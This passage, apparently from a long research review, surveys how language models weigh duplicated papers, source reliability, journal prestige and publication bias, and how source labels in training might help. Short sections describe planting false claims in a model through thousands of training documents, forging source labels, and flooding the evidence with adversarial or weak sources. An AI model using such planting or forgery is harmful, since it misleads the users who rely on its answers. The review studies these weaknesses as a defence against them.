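The models responded mainly to a second copy of one user's table, even though a copy is not new evidence. A second user's agreement might be, but when the second user's name appeared without another table, the models still favoured the government's answer. They switched to the user's answer when one user's table appeared twice. Crediting the second copy to a different user instead of the same one added only about 4 points.

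A model could overlook a second name in a table's heading, which might explain some of the weak response to a real majority but would not explain the strong response to one user's repeated table. Repetition had an even larger effect when neither answer had a named source, so named sources still mattered somewhat.

The researchers also told models to assess each source's credibility and to ignore simple repetition. This moved answers back towards the government source, but usually not far enough to restore the original ranking. The instruction reduced the effect of one user's repetition more than the effect of two users agreeing, as it should.

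Software can easily remove exact copies, but reworded ones are harder to find. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested four models on disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Each model received up to ten passages that contradicted its initial answer. Paraphrases of a single passage changed every model's answers more often than distinct passages did (76% versus 64% for a Gemini 2.5 model, and 70% versus 63% for Llama 3.1 70B).

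Some of this difference may be due to the number of passages. Each side of a question had fewer than five web passages on average, while a model could write as many paraphrases as the test needed. When distinct passages changed a model's answer, it took 1.3 to 1.5 of them on average, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases.

Repetition had less effect when the prompt already contained one passage on each side. In that case Llama 3.1 70B responded more to distinct passages than to paraphrases, though smaller models did not always do so. Naphade suggests that retrieval systems should look for dissenting documents. That could help with the supplement if someone has published a null result.

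Asking the models to reason step by step barely changed their answers. But Naphade asked for the reasoning only after the models had answered, so this result is weak evidence about models that reason first.

### Training a model to ignore repetition

The team behind *Whose Facts Win?* also trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study, to answer as if each table appeared only once. They used a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher and minimised:

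0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The term weighted 0.2 preserves the model's existing source preferences. The term weighted 0.8 penalises the model for changing its answer when one of the tables appears twice.

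The training data consisted of 1,500 conflicts between newspapers and individuals. The researchers tested the result on other invented facts, using government and social media sources absent from training, and added a prompt asking the model to consider credibility. Before the repair, repeating a table with no source shifted the model's preference away from a government table by 45.9 points. Afterwards the shift was 9.6 points, 79% smaller. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government over no source. In conflicts between the government and social media users, the effect of repetition fell by 78%.

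The repair also made the model treat two users with separate tables more like two users named above a single table. This is right if one user copied the other, but wrong if each found the answer independently. The training examples contained repeated tables but no independent sources that agreed, so the model could not learn the difference from them. A model reading the twelve supplement papers would need to discount the nine redundant ones without discounting the two small independent trials.

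The training fix was tested on only one small model, which had to choose between two lettered answers without reasoning first. The repeated tables were identical, so it is unclear whether the fix would also work on differently worded reports of the same trial.

### Whether reliable sources change answers more

Distinguishing a government agency from an anonymous user is fairly easy. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, using 132 real news sites of varying reliability and popularity. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a particular site had given some number, and asked again. They recorded the model's reply before (the prior) and after (the posterior) it saw the site's number. That number was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, chosen regardless of the site's reliability.

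Source discernment means changing an answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. Ashkinaze and colleagues define it as the rank correlation between two quantities:

|posterior − prior| and the source's reliability

The reliability score combines several existing ratings of news sites. A correlation of 1 would mean the size of the change always rose with reliability, and 0 would mean no relation.

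Across 13 models and about 670,000 trials, source discernment ranged from 0.02 to 0.06. This measure may understate how well models discern sources, because it pools questions whose answers differ greatly in size, and questions with large answers allow large changes whatever the source. A second measure avoids this by comparing two sites that made the same claim about the same question. With ties counted as half, the more reliable site changed the answer more in only 51% or 52% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

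The size of the change had a correlation of 0.07 with popularity and 0.03 with reliability. Models therefore relied about twice as much on popularity as on reliability, but only weakly on both. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to use popularity as a shortcut for judging trustworthiness.

Larger and newer models were generally better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth, but not at distinguishing reliable sources from unreliable ones. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, had a source discernment of 0.03, below GPT-4o's 0.06. Ignoring the source can be harmless when a model already knows the answer, because it then has no reason to defer to any newspaper. When GPT-5's first answer was correct, it kept that answer 92% of the time after seeing a false number.

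The models might have treated "this site said" as hearsay from the user. To check, Ashkinaze and colleagues told GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that a web search had verified the site's statement, or presented the statement as a search result. Neither wording improved source discernment.

All the sources were news outlets, so these results don't show how a model would weigh a careful medical journal against a journal full of paper mill articles. A news site's overall rating is also weak evidence of its accuracy on a specific question, such as how many pupils Angola had per teacher in 1984. Models might do better with sources whose expertise matches the question.

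### Judging a source and using the judgment

A model could fail this test because it misjudges the sources or because it doesn't act on its own judgments. Ashkinaze and colleagues separated these failures by prompting the model to rate the source from 0 to 1 and then change its answer in line with that rating.

The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the outside reliability scores, so they were partly accurate but contained many errors. With this prompt, source discernment rose to 0.09 when measured with the outside scores, and was 0.46 when measured with the models' own ratings. Models therefore followed their own ratings only loosely, even when explicitly told to use them. The 0.46 may be too high, because the models rated each site after seeing its claim and might have rated a site low just because they had already rejected its number.

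Other prompts helped in different ways:

| Instruction before the second answer | Effect |
|---|---|
| Rate the source, then update accordingly | Better source discernment |
| Treat the task as Bayesian updating | Better source discernment, but more correct answers abandoned |
| Decide whether the first answer was right | More correct answers kept |
| Think step by step | Better response to whether the claim was true |

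A developer could combine the first and third instructions, although the study doesn't test that combination.

Models can also use an answer that they reject when asked to check it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) asked 12 models, in separate trials, whether a suggested answer was correct and what their own answer was after seeing it. For example, a calculator might report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the answer is 127. On some logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they correctly rejected when asked to check them. Longer deliberation reduced this in one model.

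Kawada and Kellis describe how a model combines its initial view with a suggestion as follows:

log of final odds = w × log of prior odds + effect of the suggestion

Bayes' rule requires w, the exponent on the prior odds, to be 1. On arithmetic problems, w measured between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave too little weight to their prior beliefs. Suppose a model starts with odds of 10 to 1 against the supplement and reads a paper with a likelihood ratio of 5 in its favour. By Bayes' rule, the odds should still be 2 to 1 against. If w were 0.4, the prior odds would count as only 2.5 to 1, and the model would end up at 2 to 1 in favour.

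Suggestions that matched a model's own typical mistakes did more damage than random errors of the same frequency. A false medical claim that is common in training text could be such a mistake, so retrieving a few papers that repeat it might do more harm than retrieving the same number with unrelated errors. However, these experiments did not use medical literature.

### Preferences for particular journals and outlets

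Models also have source preferences that no user has asked for. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, studied these latent preferences in 12 models, using academic journals and conferences, news outlets, and online shops. They showed a model two versions of a research paper that differed only in where it had appeared, and asked it to choose the better one.

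Some preferences fit the paper's topic. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and medicine, but only 19% for papers on computer vision. General journals such as *PNAS* ranked highly in several fields, which suggests that prestige mattered too.

The models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index. A journal has an h5-index of 50 if 50 of its articles from the past five years have at least 50 citations each. This preference could reinforce publication bias. Positive antidepressant trials tended to appear in more highly cited journals, so a model that favours those journals may also favour positive trials even when they are no better. No study has tested this directly.

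Asking a model what it prefers can give a misleading answer. GPT-4.1 mini seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but sources with more followers when choosing between articles. In *Whose Facts Win?*, asking directly about credibility reversed a significant preference in 38 of 195 comparisons.

Khan and colleagues also had models choose among real news articles about 3,855 events. Swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models chose, although the text stayed the same. Telling the models not to favour any source hardly helped and sometimes made the preference stronger.

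Frequency in training text did not explain the rankings in any simple way. The researchers counted how often each outlet's name appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten training collections. Fox News had a high count but a low ranking, while CNN and the BBC had lower counts but high rankings. These counts don't separate praise from criticism, so the preferences could still come from the training text.

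Most of the 12 models were small, and recommending an article is not the same as treating its claims as true. But a research agent that leaves a paper out of its reading list will not use the paper's findings, so these preferences could affect an answer before the agent weighs any evidence.

### Trust that depends on the claim

A source that is reliable on one subject may know little about another. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) tested how far models generalize from a source's record of accuracy. The prompts described two villagers who had each made 20 weekly forecasts of a river's level. One had been right 18 times and the other 10 times.

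All six models used these records and were 15 to 41 percentage points more confident in a new forecast when it came from the better forecaster. Taken at face value, the records would justify a difference of about 40 points on a question with even odds. This is a much stronger response to reliability than Ashkinaze and colleagues found with news sites, probably because the prompt contained the full record, so the models did not have to recall how reliable each source was.

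The villagers then explained local events, such as by blaming a summer fever on goat pens or on the spirits of a burial ground. Five of the models gained 18 to 30 points more confidence in a natural cause when the better forecaster supported it than when the other villager did. For spiritual causes, the difference was about 0 to 6 points.

The models' near-zero initial probability for spiritual causes explains part of this contrast. When Guan set the story in a village where spirits exist, the contrast disappeared in Qwen3.5-27B but remained in four other models. Those models seem to have treated the forecasting record as more relevant to some claims than to others.

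Limiting trust this way is sensible, but the models may still have extended trust too far. Skill at forecasting a river is weak evidence that someone knows what causes fevers, so a difference of 18 to 30 points looks large. Similarly, a journal's reputation for cancer research should count for less when it publishes a trial of a sleep supplement. Guan's six models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting and three other models ran with reasoning turned off, but the prompts let all six reason briefly before answering.

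### Several publications from one trial

The experiments on repetition and on news sites used older models, and most gave them little room to reason. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.5, with medium reasoning, and used real medical papers instead of invented facts.

In one example, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the main report of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, along with a later analysis of STRIVE and a report of a separate trial, ARISE. When they asked which of the other two papers was independent of the main report, it chose ARISE in all ten attempts. In separate conversations, they gave it the main report and the later STRIVE analysis and asked it to assess the combined evidence. It marked the later analysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts.

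The same thing happened with papers on asthma and kidney disease. GPT-5.5 handled exact copies correctly in all 45 attempts across nine sets of papers. It could also recognise a shared trial when asked, but it didn't account for this when combining the evidence. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-8B, made the same mistake on some of the papers.

The main result rests on three medical examples that the researchers selected, because repeated attempts on the same papers are not independent tests. The researchers also measured whether the model labelled a paper as independent corroboration, not how much its confidence in the claim increased. A later analysis can justify a small increase in confidence without adding another trial, for instance by reporting longer follow-up.

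Krishna and colleagues then supplied trial identifiers and told the models to combine the evidence by trial. In two further examples, on HIV treatment and lung cancer, GPT-5.5's error rate fell from four in five attempts to none, and it still counted the separate trial as independent every time. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B still made the mistake in every attempt, so the instruction may work only with fairly capable models.

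A model given the twelve supplement papers could use the same method and list which trial each paper reports before judging the evidence. This works only if the papers contain enough information to match them, and that information can be scarce, as it was in the ondansetron duplicates.

### When counting each source once is too strict

An instruction to count each source only once can also discard real evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested this in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, using problems whose correct answers they could calculate. In each problem, two independent sources each made three reports about a yes-or-no fact. Every report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt stated how closely reports from the same source depended on one another.

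The table shows how much three agreeing reports from one source are worth at different levels of dependence. The last column applies these values to a case where the fact starts at even odds and all six reports support it.

| Correlation between reports from one source | Value of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 89% |
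| 0.6 | 1.3 | 83% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 78% |

Counting each source once gives 78% in every row. That estimate is right when the extra reports are pure copies, but 20 points too low when they are independent.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly in all 744 problems with independent reports, and doing so made their answers worse. Their mean squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044, equivalent to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. This increase almost exactly matches the error built into the rule, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly perfect.

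Weaker models responded differently to the instruction. GPT-6 Luna followed the rule in only 165 of the 744 problems, yet its answers improved slightly. Claude Haiku 5.5 became less accurate when reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies. The effect reversed somewhere between correlations of 0.3 and 0.6. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a model's accuracy with and without the instruction, because how closely it follows the rule doesn't show whether the rule helps.

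The prompts stated the reliability and dependence of every report, so the strongest models only had to do the calculation. Medical papers rarely provide such numbers. A model reading two analyses of the same supplement trial would have to estimate how much new evidence the second adds.

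## Training models to use information about sources

Ordinary pretraining gives a model the text of each document but usually not where the text came from, so a model that answers from its weights seldom has information about how reliable its sources were. Source-aware training adds the source, typically as a label on each document.

Researchers use such labels for three purposes. Labels can group documents by origin, so that a model learns the claims about the sleep supplement on shop pages separately from those in medical reviews. They can let a model cite the document in which it learned a fact. They might also teach a model to give reliable sources more weight. A model could do well at grouping and citing without getting better at judging reliability. For example, it might sort every passage about the supplement correctly and cite the right shop page, but still repeat the shop's claim.

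### What a label changes

A model without labels has to infer a document's origin from its wording. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes the resulting prediction as an average over the possible sources:

P(next word | text so far) = sum over sources of P(next word | text so far, source) × P(source | text so far)

Suppose again that 90% of shop pages and 40% of medical reviews say the supplement works. If the wording of a question makes the source 90% likely to be a shop page and 10% likely to be a medical review, the model predicts "works" with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 85%. If a label identifies the source as a medical review, the probability falls to 40%.

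That 40% reflects only what medical reviews report. If the reviews are too favourable because they cover only published trials, the model will reproduce their error. A user who asks the question without a source label still gets the average across sources.

### Web addresses as labels

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested labels that cost almost nothing, because web crawls already record them. Their method has two phases:

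1. For the first 90% of training, they put the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. The model sees the name, but the loss counts only the words of the document, so the model doesn't learn to predict names.
2. For the last 10%, they leave the names out, so that the model also works when nobody supplies one.

The second phase is necessary. A model trained with names throughout averaged 50.3% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning when the questions didn't include names, compared with 55.7% for a model trained the ordinary way.

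Trained with both phases, a 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% after 160 billion tokens. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. Gao and colleagues found gains across four model sizes and three training datasets, although they could run each experiment only once.

They then replaced every website's name with a random string, and the average score was still 56.7%. Evidently, it was enough for the labels to show which documents came from the same website. Labels that gave only the ending of the address, such as "org", worked less well.

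Grouping therefore seems to account for most of the benefit, but this test doesn't rule out learned trust, because a model could learn that documents under one random string are more useful than those under another. Gao and colleagues suggest that this may happen, or that the model may just organise the text better without learning anything about quality. They did not test which explanation is right.

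Source labels can also change a trained model's answers. On a set of common-sense questions, accuracy was 60.9% when the prompt began with a trivia site's address and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, raised accuracy on such questions by about six points. This influence is a weakness if the people who benefit from a claim can write its label.

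### Which labels help, and when they hurt

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi compared full web addresses with two other labels, a score for educational quality and a broad description of topic and format. Only the addresses sped up training. A model trained with them did as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model after 100 billion, but only when each test question followed five worked examples. With the question alone, the average scores were nearly equal, at 46.9% and 46.7%. Adding the quality score to the address removed the benefit. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce the gain from the two-phase method, possibly because they used different data, models and testing software.

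A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that quality scores do help if they are precise enough. Scores rounded to three values gave no improvement, but two-digit scores raised the average from 46.7% to 47.3%, close to the 47.7% for addresses. Specific topics also worked better than broad ones. Combining an address with a precise quality score gave no lasting advantage.

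Even adding the same five meaningless tokens to every document raised the average to 47.1%, so some of the benefit of labels may not come from the information in them. The model's attention to these tokens differed between good and bad documents, so it had apparently detected differences in quality from the text alone.

Labels can also make a model worse at inferring what kind of text it is processing. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial sentences from 32 different grammars. Five labels together identified the grammar, and half of the training sentences carried labels. The table shows how often each model completed an unlabelled sentence grammatically, given its first few tokens.

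| Labels in training | First 5 tokens | First 10 | First 25 | First 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| Three of the five | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Given only five tokens, the models trained with three or five labels almost always failed because they had not learned to infer the grammar from so little text. Longer openings made the grammar clear, and training with three labels then gave a small advantage. A question like "Does this supplement improve sleep?" is also short and gives little indication of which kind of source should answer it. If real language behaves like these grammars, training with detailed labels could make answers to such questions worse unless the system supplies a label. But artificial grammars are much simpler than medical writing, and Higuchi and colleagues did not finetune their models to answer users.

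*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose developers put labels for content type, language, subject and source before each training document. *MAPLE* (2026) found that keeping information about origin in news text gave a modest but consistent benefit on questions whose right answer depends on the country. A label helps there because several answers are valid and the model has to pick one. The supplement is a harder case, because if shops and medical reviews disagree about whether it works, at least one group is wrong in every country.

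### Citing the document behind an answer

If a model could name the papers behind its answer, a user could check whether they all describe the same trial. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to teach this to a model with 1.1 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 documents containing facts about invented people and gave each a short identifier. They trained the model on all the documents, taught it to answer questions about half of them and cite the right identifier, and then tested it on the other half.

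Placing a document's identifier only once, at the beginning or end, worked poorly. Khalifa and colleagues think the model linked it to the document as a whole instead of to each fact. Repeating it after every sentence worked much better. When the model answered correctly, its first choice of document was also correct 47% of the time. Its answers improved too, from 81% correct without identifiers to 89%. But the repetition added about 80% more tokens and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A compromise was to put the identifier only at the end and train the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

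The training data also had to include several copies of each document, each with its sentences in a different order. Copying a fact into other documents improved the answers but not the citations.

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to Wikipedia, ordinary web pages and scientific preprints. They added synthetic text that restates a document's facts in varied ways and includes its identifier. Combining citations from memory with citations of retrieved documents also made their system less vulnerable to irrelevant search results.

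A correct citation lets a reader find the source of a claim, but the claim may still be false. Khalifa and colleagues put each fact in exactly one document, so they didn't test how their model handles sources that disagree. To save money, they suggest labelling only sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. This could make a model's knowledge look better supported than it is, because unlabelled shop pages would still influence its answers without being cited.

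### Learning which sources to trust

*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, suggests that capable models trained with source labels could learn to judge sources, but does not test this. One obstacle it identifies is that models seldom see several documents on the same subject together during training, so they have few chances to compare them directly.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) showed that a model can learn about reliability even when the relevant statements are in separate documents. The researchers replaced the names in facts about 4,000 famous people with random aliases. Definitions then linked aliases to people, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with a tag, a random six-character string with no prior meaning for the model.

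The main experiment used a model with 2.8 billion parameters and had two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions and, in separate documents, on questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, so if one linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. Definitions with the unreliable tag never matched. An alias supposedly belonging to Socrates might have lived in the UK.
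2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases for different people. There were no questions or answers this time, so only the tags hinted at which definitions were reliable.

When the researchers asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those whose definitions carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 repetitions. The model had learned to predict the words of both kinds of definition equally well, but it used the definitions tagged as reliable more when answering questions.

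After the first stage, a definition with the reliable tag changed the model's weights in a direction more similar to the change from the matching questions and answers than a definition without that tag did. This is probably why learning the definition also moved the model towards the right answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not know what causes this similarity. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) proposes that the model infers the source's reliability because this explains the earlier answers. That describes the result well, but the second stage contained no answers to predict, so nothing in it directly rewarded the model for using the inference.

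The effect became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models, partly because the task requires background knowledge, such as the fact that Socrates did not live in the UK. On a simpler task about numbers, a model with only 70 million parameters showed a weak version of the same effect.

The model also responded to how reliable each tag was. When only half the definitions with a tag were true, the model ignored the tag. When 95% of definitions with the good tag were true and 95% of those with the bad tag were false, the model absorbed false definitions with the good tag more than true definitions with the bad one, even though its training included answers that contradicted the false ones. A model might similarly absorb the occasional errors of a journal that is usually right.

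One result from the second stage remains unexplained. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. If the first stage had only taught the model to trust the reliable tag, it should have done at least as well on definitions with that tag. When the researchers merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag. All of this comes from toy data, so it is unclear how strong the effect would be in ordinary pretraining.

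"Reliable" in this experiment means consistent with the rest of the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could therefore treat a conspiracy theory or common misunderstanding as reliable because many texts agree with it. Publication bias could have this effect too. Other papers cited the positive antidepressant trials about three times as often as the negative ones, so a positive result would usually agree with more of the training text. The model might then learn to treat journals as reliable when other texts repeat their findings.

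### Why famous names made little difference

Slocum and colleagues planted false claims in a model and found that citing famous people and institutions hardly affected how far the model adopted the claims. They tested credibility because of the earlier work on tags. Both results can be right, because the experiments differ in several ways.

In Krasheninnikov's training data, each tag was attached to definitions of about 1,000 aliases, and the definitions with a given tag were either all correct or all incorrect. Ordinary training text may never provide such a consistent record for a university or a newspaper. The tags also always appeared in the same place, while the names in Slocum's documents were scattered through several hundred words.

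The studies also used very different amounts of text. Each alias had one short definition, while Slocum's team used 40,000 documents per claim. That was enough to implant most claims regardless of which sources the documents cited, so a better source could add little. If this is the main reason the results differed, labels might affect claims that appear rarely but do much less against a false claim that thousands of documents repeat.

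Slocum and colleagues also put the same tag before every planted document to keep the model from raising the subject in unrelated conversations. The tag worked, but it did not greatly weaken the model's acceptance of the claim when someone asked about it.

### Labels for scientific papers

Developers could label each paper with facts that bear on its reliability. The experiments with web pages used addresses, topics and educational quality as labels, and mostly measured general knowledge. They make it plausible that a model would use labels on scientific papers, but give little reason to think it would learn to discount a sponsored trial.

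| Label | Where developers could get it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Disclosure statements | Authors often leave out their ties |
| Registration | Public registries | Researchers can register one main outcome and emphasise another |
| Sample size | The paper or its registry entry | A large sample doesn't remove bias, and a paper mill can invent one |
| Replication | Later studies, matched to the original | A small replication can miss a real effect |
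| Retraction | Retraction databases | Retractions after training don't reach the weights |

Funding labels would have the most serious gaps. If authors disclosed conflicts as rarely as in the social media research that Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked, labels based on disclosures would make about three in five conflicted articles look independent. They would also penalise authors who disclosed their conflicts.

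A label showing only that a trial was registered would not have helped with the older antidepressants, because the companies had registered even the trials that the journals misreported. A useful label would record whether the published outcome was the planned one, which requires comparing each article with its registry entry.

Some of this work takes a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues had a model label every document by topic, which took about 1,500 hours of processor time, roughly as much as pretraining their 1.6-billion-parameter model. Extracting sample sizes and funders would also require software to read every paper. But scientific papers are only part of a training collection, and registries and retraction databases already exist.

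Accurate labels alone might not teach a model to discount sponsored claims. If most papers funded by a supplement's manufacturer praise the supplement, next-word training will teach the model to expect praise when it sees that funding label. To learn to discount the praise, the model would also need text that shows how often such papers were wrong, such as independent replications. Without that text, a developer could still ask the model to predict the result of a large, registered, independent trial. This might avoid some sponsored claims, but the prediction would reflect what published trials of that kind report.

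Labels would also need protection from forgery. If they were ordinary text, a shop could write "large independent trial" at the top of its own page. *Steerable by Design* supplies its labels through a separate channel that text in the prompt cannot alter. This prevents that kind of forgery, but it doesn't help if the original information was false.

### What a journal's name leaves out

A journal's name is the easiest label to obtain, but it doesn't show which studies went unpublished. Suppose two journals receive studies with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. One publishes everything, and 60% of the hypotheses it receives are true. The other publishes every positive result but only one null result in ten, and about 5% of the hypotheses it receives are true.

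In both journals, half of the published articles report positive results. But 96% of the positive results in the first journal are true, compared with 48% in the second. A model with only the journals' names and articles could not detect this difference by counting results. It would need a registry, replications or other evidence from outside the journals.

### Removing duplicates

Recognizing that several papers report the same trial is harder than deleting copied documents, because it takes the kind of detective work Cochrane reviewers do by hand. A company could make it even harder by changing the authors and details between papers.

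Deleting all but one paper per trial has drawbacks, because models learn facts better when the facts appear in several forms, and later papers on a trial may add new results.

Reweighting avoids some of this loss. If ten papers report or review one trial, a developer could keep them all but count each as a tenth of a paper during training. Suppose the two other supplement trials had found no benefit. Ordinary training on the twelve papers would push the probability of "works" towards 83%, since ten support it. With the new weights, it would move towards 33%, or one trial in three. This would correct for repetition but not for missing trials, and a mistake in matching papers to trials could make two independent trials count as one.

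### Adding null results

Regulators' files and trial registries contain some unpublished results, which developers could turn into short reports for training. Some evidence that training on failures helps comes from models trained on failed chemical reactions and on the outcomes of biological experiments. But many null results cannot be added this way because the researchers never wrote them up.

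Adding a few missing reports to the training data would also have little effect when the literature is large. Of the 105 antidepressant trials that de Vries and colleagues followed, 27 had no positive result and were never published. The published trials had received roughly 5,600 citations, about 4,800 of them to positive trials. If each citation counts as one mention, developers would have to include each missing report about 150 times for unsuccessful trials to be mentioned as often as successful ones. They can do that, but they would then be deciding how much support the claim should appear to have.

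Rewarding null results could also invite abuse. A competitor of the supplement's manufacturer could pay for many small trials with little chance of detecting a benefit. If a trial has only a 20% chance of detecting a real effect, a null result has a likelihood ratio of 0.84, compared with 0.21 at 80% power. About nine null results from these weak trials would provide as much evidence as one null result at 80% power, but if each trial were reported once, the training data would contain nine times as many mentions of the weak trials.

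## How much weight a model should give to volume

However developers train a model, it needs a policy for answering when many papers agree. It could follow the majority, give the papers less weight because of how they came to be published, defer to trusted sources, or report the disagreement and give a range. To compare these policies, suppose the twelve favourable supplement papers come from five trials, all of which found a benefit. A registry lists nine trials of the supplement, and the other four have not reported results.

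### Following the majority

The best argument for counting sources is Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) cites as a reason to have several reviewers screen papers. If sources answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more accurate as the number of sources grows. If each source is right 60% of the time, the majority of 11 sources is right 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right 98%.

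The theorem also works in reverse. Suppose the supplement is useless, but 30% of trials find a benefit. If all of those trials are published but only a tenth of the null results are, about 81% of published trials will report a benefit. Each published trial then has a 19% chance of being right, so the majority among 11 of them will be wrong 99% of the time, and adding more trials makes a wrong majority even more likely.

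Counting reports also fails if a model treats copies as separate. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 19% of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. They then showed models false claims about invented people. The model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not accept significantly more claims after seeing copies, and it accepted none when told in a note that the copies all came from one wire story. But it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently, even though different wording is weak evidence of independence.

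Removing copies before the model sees them helps. When Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into real articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies, its rate of accepting them fell from roughly 60% to 9%. The rate was still 34% when the copier reworded the story and invented new details. Outlets that agree to spread the same false claim without copying one another remain an unsolved problem.

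This repetition also occurs in drug research. In *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018) looked for published data from 32 antidepressant trials that had no article of their own. They found 107 articles that pooled data from several trials and together included 23 of the 32. Two trials of duloxetine appeared in 44 and 36 articles. Of the 107 articles, 88 had a positive message and only five had a negative one, always about side effects. Only four gave separate results on whether the drug worked better than a placebo, the question the trials were designed to answer.

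Some software already counts claims this way. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes a tool for clinicians that scores each hypothesis by the share of non-duplicate claims pointing in the same direction. The tool uses this score to help set the level of evidence for its recommendations. The twelve supplement papers would look like a perfect consensus unless the tool recognised that several of them shared a trial.

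A majority vote is still a reasonable default if few sources have a reason to mislead. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024), a majority vote was correct on 74% of one set of questions when one source was adversarial, about the same as a vote weighted by each source's estimated reliability. With seven, the majority vote fell to 31% and the weighted vote to 55%.

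### Discounting for selection

A model that can search the registry can count trials instead of papers and consider the unpublished ones. Suppose each trial has 80% power, and flexible analysis has raised the false positive rate to 30%. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, for a positive trial and 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29, for a null trial. The table starts from a 20% chance that the supplement works.

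| What the model counts | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the supplement works |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve papers as independent trials | 129,000 | over 99.9% |
| Five positive trials | 135 | 97% |
| Five positive trials and two null ones | 11 | 73% |
| Five positive trials and four null ones | 0.9 | 18% |

The nine trials in the last row hardly favour either answer, even though five of them found a benefit. With these error rates, nine trials would produce an average of 7.2 positive results if the supplement worked and 2.7 if it didn't, and five is almost exactly halfway between.

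The antidepressant trials give some reason to assume that the four missing trials were null. Of the 105 trials that de Vries and colleagues followed, nine were never published in an article, and the FDA had judged none of the nine positive. But a trial can also go unreported because it is still running or because it never recruited enough patients. Suppose researchers abandon one registered trial in ten for reasons unrelated to its result, and all the other missing trials were null. The overall likelihood ratio is then about 2.9, and the probability that the supplement works is 42%. If they abandon one in four, the probability rises to 71%.

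The registry can overcount or undercount trials. Van Valkenhoef, Loane and Zarin (2016), in *Previously unidentified duplicate registrations of clinical trials*, warn that one trial can appear under several registrations, which would make the number of missing trials look too high. *Locating unregistered and unreported data* describes studies that researchers neither registered nor reported.

The false positive rate matters more than the missing trials. If it were 5% instead of 30%, five positive trials and four null ones would favour the supplement by about 2,060 to 1, because a useless supplement would hardly ever succeed in five of nine trials. A model should check whether the published outcomes are the ones the researchers registered in advance. If they all are, the supplement probably works even if every missing trial found no effect.

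Without a registry, the model would have to guess what share of null results get published. If a third do, the five positive trials imply a 75% chance that the supplement works. If only a tenth do, the chance is 39%. Having to guess is the main weakness of discounting, because a model that invents the publication rate can justify almost any answer.

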